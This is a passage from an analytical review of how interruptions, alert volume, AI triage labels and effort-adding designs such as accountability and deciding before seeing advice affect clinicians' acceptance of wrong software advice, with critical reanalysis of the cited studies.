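Besides training its staff, a hospital can change the conditions they work in. Two common proposals are to interrupt them less and show them fewer alerts. If people accept wrong advice because their tasks demand too much of them, both should help.

### How interruptions and alerts load memory

Suppose a doctor is about to lower a patient's dose because of a poor kidney result when the phone rings. During the call, the doctor has to remember what they were doing and what they planned to do next. Sloane, Donkin and colleagues (2023), in *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making*, cite experiments in which as little as two seconds' warning helped people resume a task with fewer errors. People can use that time to memorize where they are in the task.

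A doctor has to stop and decide whether each alert matters, even if dismissing it takes only a second. When most alerts don't matter, most of these interruptions distract the doctor without helping.

In *Cognitive Load Theory and Its Impact on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes two small studies of how often people fail to resume interrupted tasks. In one, 18 emergency department workers resumed 87% of their interrupted tasks. In the other, a simulation, ten intensive care nurses forgot 5.5% of theirs, at least temporarily.

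AHRQ's main concern is that such demands can fill working memory. Clinicians then rely on fast, intuitive thinking and may not switch to slower analysis when a case calls for it. In AHRQ's example, a hospital doctor who is reading messages and moving between duplicate records correctly diagnoses heart failure but overlooks a new cough and a slight fever, and so misses pneumonia.

To prevent this, AHRQ suggests limiting how many patients each doctor has, adjusted for the complexity of their cases. It also suggests simpler record displays, quieter emergency rooms, and message systems that hold non-urgent messages at error-prone times. AHRQ presents these ideas as hypotheses and acknowledges that little research has shown that high load causes worse diagnosis. It cites Balint and colleagues, who found that radiology trainees were 12% more likely to make an error when they had one phone call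 more than average. However, busy shifts may also bring harder scans, which could explain some of the errors.

Patient Safety Solutions' *Interruptions in the ED* (2018) summarises a study of emergency doctors by Johanna Westbrook's group. The doctors made 19% fewer prescribing errors for every 10 extra points on a 75-point test of working memory. That fits AHRQ's account, but workload had no effect on their error rates.

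AHRQ's aim is more accurate diagnosis in general, which need not mean that doctors reject more wrong advice from software.

### Trials of fewer interruptions

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a ‘Do not interrupt’ bundled intervention to reduce interruptions*, randomly assigned four of eight wards at an Adelaide hospital to the intervention. On those four wards, nurses wore a "do not interrupt" vest while giving medicines, staff learned ways to divert interruptions, and the hospital asked patients to cooperate.

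Observers watched 227 nurses give 4,781 doses. At the start, nurses were interrupted 57 times per 100 doses, and nearly nine in ten interruptions had nothing to do with the medicine. On wards where nurses wore vests as part of the programme, unrelated interruptions fell from 50 to 34 per 100 doses. Compared with the other wards, the programme prevented about 15 such interruptions per 100 doses. Nurses complained that the vests were hot, cumbersome and time-consuming, and only 48% would have supported making the programme hospital policy.

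The trial did not measure medication errors. *Effectiveness of a 'do not interrupt' vest intervention to reduce medication errors* (Berdot, Vilfaillot and colleagues, 2021) measured them in 29 units of four French hospitals. The table shows the percentage of doses with at least one error or interruption.

| | Before the trial | During the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, units with vests | 4.9% | 7.1% |
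| Errors, other units | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| Interruptions, units with vests | 13.4% | 15.0% |
| Interruptions, other units | 23.8% | 20.8% |

The vests had no significant effect on errors (p = 0.36) or interruptions (p = 0.35), although nurses wore them for 90% of the doses. The units with vests had fewer interruptions during the trial, but they already had fewer at the start. Berdot and colleagues planned the trial to detect a 45% fall in errors, so it could have missed a small benefit.

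Interruptions also had little connection with errors in these hospitals. During the trial, nurses made errors with 76 of 1,099 interrupted doses (6.9%) and 322 of 4,927 uninterrupted ones (6.5%). Yet 93% of the 29 nurses who answered a survey believed interruptions led to errors. More than half of the 29 thought the vest was not useful, and over a quarter thought it made people interrupt them more.

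Sloane and colleagues report much more favourable results, with vests reducing interruptions by 75% and medication errors by 66%. These figures match those from a study by Verweij and colleagues, which compared the same wards before and after vests were introduced and had no control group. The most frequent errors in that study were failures to identify the patient, wrong times and wrong records, none of which the French trial counted. In *Evidence Briefings on Interventions* (2021), the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care lists 11 studies in which such measures reduced interruptions and five in which they reduced errors. It warns that only two studies were randomised, and one of those found no significant difference in interruptions or errors.

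Simulation provides better evidence that interruptions can cause errors. Santomauro, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Interruptions to intensive care nurses and clinical errors and procedural failures*, had 70 nurses prepare and give intravenous medicines to a manikin. They interrupted half the nurses 3 times and the other half 12 times, assigning nurses to the two groups alternately rather than at random. The nurses interrupted 12 times made twice as many clinical errors, such as giving the wrong dose (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.8). They also made 20% more procedural mistakes, mainly lapses in sterile technique.

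The two groups' load ratings on the NASA questionnaire did not differ significantly. Interruptions can therefore cause errors without people noticing much extra load, perhaps because forgetting a step takes no effort. This is another reason not to treat load ratings as a measure of task demand.

The interruptions in this experiment were deliberately disruptive, but most were useful. In one, a colleague phoned to say that the patient's blood sugar had dropped, so the nurse needed to reduce the insulin. A nurse protected from interruptions would have missed that message. Berdot and colleagues cite research in which patients hesitated to raise urgent matters with nurses in vests. Santomauro and colleagues describe a hospital where vests reduced interruptions from patients but increased those from other nurses.

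Another approach is to accept the interruptions and make the work easier to resume or check. *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* describes a chemotherapy simulation in which nurses were more likely to make errors when interrupted. The researchers then developed safeguards and tested them on interrupted nurses. In a before-and-after comparison, the share of nurses who made errors programming a pump fell from 17 of 18 to 11 of 19, which is still more than half.

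Interruptions seem to do less harm to diagnosis. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* (Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues, 2022) describes three experiments that gave written cases to 150 hospital residents and interrupted about half of them. In the first experiment, the residents could reread the case afterwards, which made resuming easy. In the second, they could not return to the first part of the case, and the interruptions were realistic requests from colleagues. In the third, they were also under time pressure.

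Interrupted residents were no less accurate in any of the experiments. In the second and largest, they scored 0.95 on average, compared with 0.94 for the others, but took significantly longer. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores runs from -0.15 to 0.15, so a moderate effect on accuracy is still possible. The interrupted residents may have stayed accurate by taking more time, which a clinician with patients waiting may not be able to do.

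None of these studies tested whether people followed wrong advice from software, and the hospital in Adelaide still prescribed on paper. No trial seems to have reduced distraction in clinical work and then measured how often clinicians accepted such advice. The closest evidence is the prescribing experiment with medical students, in which an interruption did not change automation bias.

### Alerts that clinicians ignore

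Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts, according to earlier research cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). The usual explanation is "alert fatigue", which can mean that clinicians are too overloaded to pick out the alerts that matter, or that they become used to an alert and stop responding to it.

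Ancker and colleagues compared these explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. From 2010 to 2013, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. They typically accepted about 19% of the reminders but less than 1% of the drug alerts.

Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate among clinicians. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits per year made no difference. Only one of six new reminders, for flu vaccination, lost its effect after an early peak, probably because many patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Ancker and colleagues conclude that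 overload explains the pattern better than habituation.

The 30% lower acceptance rate does not necessarily mean that clinicians acted on many fewer reminders. For example, a clinician who accepts 20% of three reminders acts on 0.6 per visit, and one who sees four reminders and accepts 14%, a 30% lower rate, acts on 0.56. Clinicians may have had time for about the same number of reminders however many appeared, or only about that many may have been useful.

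Clinicians can ignore repeated reminders without being overloaded by them. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. A doctor who has already decided that a reminder does not apply to a patient has good reason to dismiss it again.

The measures of load were also indirect. The number of visits per year is a weak indicator of how rushed a clinician is during any one of them, and the researchers had no data on interruptions or time pressure. They could not tell which alerts were right either, so they could not determine whether load affected automation bias.

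Ancker and colleagues cite a smaller study by Miller and colleagues in which experts did judge whether clinicians' overrides of drug interaction alerts were appropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts that appeared at the same time. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that too many alerts can lead clinicians to ignore correct ones.

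That is the opposite of a commission error, yet both could come from a lack of time to check. Hurried people tend to do whatever lets them continue fastest, which often means accepting a recommended dose but dismissing a warning. The same heavy workload could therefore lead them to accept one kind of advice too often and another kind too rarely.

### When fewer alerts make silence more convincing

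Clinicians can ignore alerts and still rely on the software that produces them. Alshahrani, Marriott and Cox (2020), in *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, interviewed 23 prescribers at a British hospital. The prescribers said they expected the system to prevent errors and felt this made them complacent, but they also described clicking through its warnings without thinking. Someone who does both gets little protection from a correct alert and may still take the absence of one as a sign of safety.

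Removing unimportant alerts should make clinicians take the rest more seriously, but acceptance rates can exaggerate the benefit. In one hospital described by Ancker and colleagues, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant alerts, so acceptance doubled from 7% to 14%. If the hospital had removed 50 of every 100 alerts, and pharmacists had been overriding all 50, acceptance would have risen from 7 in 100 to 7 in 50, doubling the rate without any change in the pharmacists' behavior.

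Fewer alerts could also lead clinicians to check less when no alert appears. In the invented example below, 20 of every 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and removing alerts stops the software from flagging three of those 20.

| Invented figures | Many alerts | Few alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous prescriptions with an alert | 18 | 15 |
| Doctors act on the alert | 6 | 12 |
| Dangerous prescriptions without an alert | 2 | 5 |
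| Doctors find the problem themselves | 1 | 1 |
| Total caught | 7 | 13 |

In this example, removing alerts nearly doubles the number of dangerous prescriptions that doctors catch. But they also miss four dangerous prescriptions that had no alert, instead of one, partly because they now find only a fifth of such prescriptions instead of half. If they acted on only 6 of the 15 remaining alerts, they would catch no more dangerous prescriptions than before, although their response rate would have risen from 33% to 40%. A hospital would have to look for errors among prescriptions that had no alert to find this out.

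Poor alerts may even keep some people watching for problems themselves. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant reported no fatigue because staff did not rely on the alerts. Others complained that a lack of useful alerts forced them to search for information by hand. Searching by hand is inefficient, but it is the kind of checking that people with automation bias skip.

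But leaving clinicians with large numbers of alerts also causes problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors, and 30 of them reported mainly negative effects. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was deteriorating, and sometimes switched alarms off.

### AI worklists and drafted replies

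Radiology departments now use AI to sort scans before anyone reads them. A "normal" label works much like the absence of an alert, because it suggests that the radiologist need not look hard. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on such a system at 12 German sites, where two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. The system labelled 57% of examinations as normal. It also warned radiologists when they were about to clear an examination it had rated highly suspicious.

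Radiologists detected cancer in 6.7 per 1,000 women when they read examinations with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 without it, after adjustment for differences between the groups. They agreed with 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled normal and 30 seconds on those without a label. Examinations labelled normal are probably easier to read, so the difference does not show that the label made them less careful. The study did not record reading times without AI, but the system also classified the examinations in the comparison group without showing the result, so the published counts allow a rough check.

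| Examinations the AI classified as normal | At least one radiologist used AI | Neither used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed by a panel, per 10,000 | 519 | 509 |
| Women recalled, per 10,000 | 123 | 108 |
| Cancers found, per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists found 20 cancers among these examinations when at least one radiologist used AI, and 25 in the smaller group where none did. If the groups were otherwise alike, that would be about 45% fewer cancers found per woman, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 69% fewer to no difference. We would expect this if the label led some radiologists to overlook cancers that the AI had missed.

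But radiologists who used AI referred slightly more of these examinations for discussion and recalled more of the women, which suggests that they were still looking for problems. Radiologists also chose whether to use AI for each examination, and may have used it more for cases that already looked normal. The figures justify a closer study but do not establish automation bias. Even if the label did cause some missed cancers, the warnings seem to have prevented many more.

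Most field studies of AI in clinical work provide less evidence than this. The 2026 study *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* measured how efficiently eight radiologists reported on chest X-rays, but not the AI's accuracy. The survey *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* found that many radiologists considered false alarms about brain bleeds a major barrier to using the tool.

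False alarms can outnumber correct alerts even when a tool is accurate, because most scans show no bleed. If 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the tool flags 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will produce 19 correct alerts and 49 false ones. Radiologists who learned to doubt its alerts would often be right, but they might still trust it when it flagged nothing.

Hospitals also use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, partly to reduce clinicians' workload. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In trials with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always edited the ones they used. Many felt the drafts reduced their burden, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

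Frequent editing suggests that clinicians do not send the drafts blindly. However, the studies commonly measured how much of the text clinicians changed, and a clinician can rewrite the greeting and still miss a wrong dose. A better test would put known errors into some drafts, under safe conditions, and compare how many of the errors clinicians correct when they have few messages waiting and when they have many.

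The little evidence on workload and trust in AI links higher workload to lower trust. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* lists a study in which higher cognitive workload reduced clinicians' trust in an AI decision aid. Rejc found a similar association in the laboratory. Clinicians may still follow software they distrust when they have no time to do anything else.

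## Interventions that add effort

Hospitals cut interruptions and alerts partly to leave clinicians more capacity for checking. Other interventions add effort so that people use more of the capacity they already have, for example by holding them accountable or by hiding the advice until they have given their own answer. This extra work takes time, but it could help if people accept wrong advice to save effort. If they accept it mainly because they are overloaded, the extra work should not help and might do harm.

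### Accountability for accuracy

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, tested whether people check an aid more when they have to answer for their work. The 181 participants did a flight-monitoring task like the one in Skitka's experiments described earlier. Different groups were accountable for their overall performance, the accuracy of their responses, their speed, or how well they tracked a moving target.

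Participants held accountable for overall performance or accuracy checked more and made fewer errors, but those held accountable for speed or tracking did not. Everyone had the same tasks, so the people who checked more either had spare capacity or diverted capacity from another task.

Accountability helped only when people had to answer for something that depended on checking, so accountability alone can't explain the improvement. People may have put in more effort because they had a clear goal. In that case, telling them that accuracy mattered most might have worked as well. Testing this would have required a group with that goal and no accountability. Either way, a radiology department that judges its staff by how fast they report should not expect that accountability to make them check the AI's advice.

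*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later experiment in which 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but accountability removed this difference. This is consistent with accountable students relying more on their own search, since always following the aid would have produced twice as many errors at 60% reliability as at 80%.

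Making people accountable has had less effect in other settings. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect among pilots, who may feel responsible for a flight regardless of what an experimenter tells them. In the hiring experiment described earlier, a reminder of legal responsibility did not significantly increase checking either, perhaps because it did not tell people what to check.

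### Bonuses and immediate feedback

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on "cognitive surrender", the term it uses for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave consider this a broader tendency than automation bias, but they measured accuracy when the AI was right, when it was wrong and when there was no AI, so their results can be compared with the others here.

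Participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost $12 together, and the notebook costs $10 more than the pen. Many people say the pen costs $2, but it costs $1. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

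In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The automation bias was therefore about 14 percentage points, the drop from 45.8% to 31.5%. People opened the chatbot on only 53% of the puzzles it got wrong. If it influenced them only when they opened it, it raised their error rate by about 27 points on the puzzles where they opened it and it was wrong.

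People who opened the chatbot adopted its wrong answer about 80% of the time. This figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many of them would have given the same answer without it. People working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong.

In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. Participants who consulted the chatbot adopted its wrong answers 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. In the combined data from all three experiments, time pressure reduced accuracy by 13.5 percentage points without the chatbot and by 11.3 points when the chatbot was wrong. Automation bias was therefore about two points lower under time pressure, which does not support the load explanation.

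Shaw and Nave nevertheless report that time pressure increased surrender (p = 0.044). Their analysis compares people who adopted a wrong answer with those who rejected it and then solved the puzzle. But in the second experiment, the time limit also reduced the share of puzzles people solved without the chatbot, from 46.9% to 32.6%, so it would have made successful rejections rarer even if nobody had become more willing to defer.

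In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for participants without bonuses or feedback. They also accepted more of its right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had not simply become more suspicious of it.

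The error rates are less encouraging about automation bias itself.

| Puzzles answered wrongly | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 57.6% | 35.8% |
| Chatbot right | 31.5% | 19.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 69.3% | 54.5% |
| Automation bias | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |

Bonuses and feedback reduced errors in all three situations, but more when people worked alone than when the chatbot was wrong. Automation bias rose by 7 points, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a 3-point fall to a 17-point rise, so the increase may be due to chance. The most likely explanation for the higher rejection rate is that people tried harder, solved more puzzles and so recognised more wrong answers. Making fewer mistakes is still a benefit, but wrong chatbot answers raised people's error rate, compared with working alone, by at least as much as before.

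The experiment did not test bonuses and feedback separately. Feedback may have mattered more, because it showed people within seconds that the chatbot had misled them, much as Manzey and colleagues' students learned from an early failure.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

In Dolan's article on these experiments, Shaw recommends forming an answer first and then using AI to challenge or refine it. A system can enforce this by hiding its advice until the user has answered. This is called cognitive forcing, a design that makes people stop and think when they make a decision. The "Verify" prompt that failed in Skitka's experiment was a weaker measure because people could ignore it.

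Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing with AI advice in *To trust or to think*. Their 199 participants made choices about nutrition. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

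The designs also did more for people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, such people were already less likely to be misled by the chatbot, so cognitive forcing may do the least for the people who need it most. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the results for asking were combined with those for the other designs, so it is also unclear which design worked.

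Kokje and colleagues tested two ways of holding back advice. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from a real face-recognition program that was right for 92.5% of the pairs. In one experiment, 80 people saw the program's verdict automatically for half the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the rest. They pressed the key for only 26.5% of the pairs that required it. When the program was right, participants were slightly less accurate if they had to ask for its verdict (p = 0.049). When it was wrong, they were somewhat more accurate if they had to ask, but the difference was not significant.

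People who asked for a verdict tended to follow it, probably because they were unsure. In a related experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict but had to ask for the program's similarity score for the faces. They followed the verdict less often when they asked for the score, even if the verdict was right. They apparently asked because they already doubted the verdict.

In the last experiment, 86 people had to decide on some of the pairs before seeing the program's verdict. They then saw the verdict only if it contradicted their answer, and could change their mind. For other pairs, they saw the verdict from the start. The table shows errors as a share of all decisions in each condition.

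| | Verdict shown from the start | Decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Program right, person wrong | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Program wrong, person wrong | 2.12% | 2.82% |
| All errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed and selective advice can reduce overreliance but also lead people to use less of the correct advice. The totals in this experiment show the opposite pattern. People who decided first made significantly fewer errors when the program was right and significantly more when it was wrong. The difference in overall accuracy was not significant.

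The conclusion is based on how people responded to the verdicts they saw. But people who decided first saw a verdict only when they already disagreed with it, so they were bound to agree with it less often. Kokje and colleagues also attribute the extra errors when the program was wrong to cases where people made the same mistake as the program and so saw no verdict, which make up 1.92 of the 2.82 percentage points. However, people who saw the verdict from the start must also have made mistakes of their own, and the 2.12% includes those mistakes.

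First answers are a fairer baseline because people gave them without help. For the pairs that the program got wrong, 25.6% of first answers were wrong, and this rose to 37.6% after people saw the contradictions, an automation bias of 12 points. When the verdict was on the screen from the start, the error rate was 28.3%, about 3 points above that baseline. A program that appears only when it disagrees may work like an alarm, and people changed their answer 44% of the time when it appeared. These estimates are imprecise because each person saw at most three wrong verdicts in each condition.

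Clinicians who decide before seeing the advice can be misled too, as the general practitioners in Goddard's experiment were. But the experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so deciding first may still have protected some doctors.

### When more caution causes more errors

Any measure that makes people more sceptical can prevent some errors and cause others. It reduces the total only if:

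share of advice that is wrong × fall in errors with wrong advice > share that is right × rise in errors with right advice

In the invented example below, the error rate for people who see advice immediately is 60% when the advice is wrong and 4% when it is right. For people who have to decide before seeing it, the rates are 40% and 6%.

| Errors per 1,000 cases (invented) | Advice shown immediately | Decide first |
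|---|---|---|
| Aid wrong in 5% of cases: errors with wrong advice | 30 | 20 |
| Aid wrong in 5% of cases: errors with right advice | 38 | 57 |
| Total | 68 | 77 |
| Aid wrong in 20% of cases: errors with wrong advice | 120 | 80 |
| Aid wrong in 20% of cases: errors with right advice | 32 | 48 |
| Total | 152 | 128 |

Deciding first prevents a third of the errors made when the advice is wrong in both cases, but it increases total errors when the aid is wrong only 5% of the time. At these rates, it reduces total errors only if the aid is wrong in more than about 9% of cases. The harm from each kind of error also matters. If following wrong advice did twice as much harm as rejecting right advice, the two designs would do almost equal harm even with the more accurate aid (98 units compared with 97).

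Interventions that add effort may have little room to improve accuracy. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study of knee scans in which AI raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias, so removing all of that bias would have raised accuracy by less than two percentage points. An intervention that did this but also lost a fifth of the 9.2 points gained from the AI would have left the clinicians no better off.

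### Temporary return to manual control

An intervention does not have to add effort to every decision. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a short period of manual work improves people's later monitoring of automation. Participants did the same tasks as in the 1993 experiment over three 30-minute sessions, with the engine task again automated. In the middle of the second session, one group did the engine task manually for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Another group did so only if their own monitoring had been poor. Both arrangements improved later monitoring.

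Taking over the engines for ten minutes gave people more to do. Once the automation resumed, they had the same three tasks as before but monitored it better, so a lighter workload cannot explain the improvement. Reading the gauges during the takeover may have made people quicker at reading them, or broken the habit of ignoring them. The result fits the earlier finding that people monitor better when the automation's reliability keeps changing.

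Radiologists could do something similar by reading an occasional batch of scans without AI. This might also help them keep their skills. Shaw and Nave cite a study of colonoscopy that linked repeated use of AI to worse performance without it. The department could run the AI after the radiologist had finished and review any disagreements, so that patients in those batches still benefited from it. But the flight experiment concerned how well people monitor gauges, and a radiologist who reads well without AI might still defer to it when using it again.

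### Extra effort in a busy clinic

If deciding before seeing the system's advice added 20 seconds to each of 90 prescriptions a day, a doctor would lose half an hour. Some of that time would come from other patients, whose care might then suffer in ways that a study of prescribing errors would not record.

Thinking independently also helps less when time is short. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people who used the chatbot at most once solved 51.5% of the puzzles without a time limit and 34.0% with one. Under the limit, regular users solved 71.3% when the chatbot was right but 12.1% when it was wrong. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, hurried people have more to gain from good advice and little ability to solve problems on their own when the advice is bad.

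Kokje and colleagues suggest delayed advice for high-risk work, such as passport control and healthcare, and immediate advice where the risk is low and saving time matters more. It is unclear from this which timing would suit an emergency department, where mistakes are dangerous and time is short.

Users who dislike these designs could also undermine them. Prescribers who click through warnings without thinking could just as easily enter any first answer to reveal the advice. The hospital's records would then wrongly show that they had decided independently. A trial lasting an afternoon might miss this, because people may take a new step seriously at first and learn to get around it later.

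Adding effort can be compatible with reducing load. A clearer screen lowers task demand, while accountability and cognitive forcing are meant to raise the effort people put into checking. The two aims conflict when a hospital treats low load ratings as the goal. The students who missed prescribing errors reported lower load, so an intervention that improves checking might raise those ratings.

A hospital could also combine the two approaches, since higher pay and an easily checked path each reduced overreliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments. For example, a prescribing system could ask the doctor to enter a dose first. Only if its own dose differed would it respond, showing that dose beside the patient's kidney result and the relevant line from a drug reference. The doctor would have extra work only when the doses differed, and would then have evidence for deciding which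 dose was right. People in the face-matching experiment had no such evidence.

This arrangement would do nothing about mistakes that the doctor and the software both made. It would also be hard to apply to software that warns of dangerous drug combinations, because the doctor would have to review the whole medication list before seeing any alerts, and the system could not distinguish a careful review from a pause. A hospital might reserve this review for patients taking the most dangerous drugs, for whom half a minute of a doctor's time is easiest to justify.
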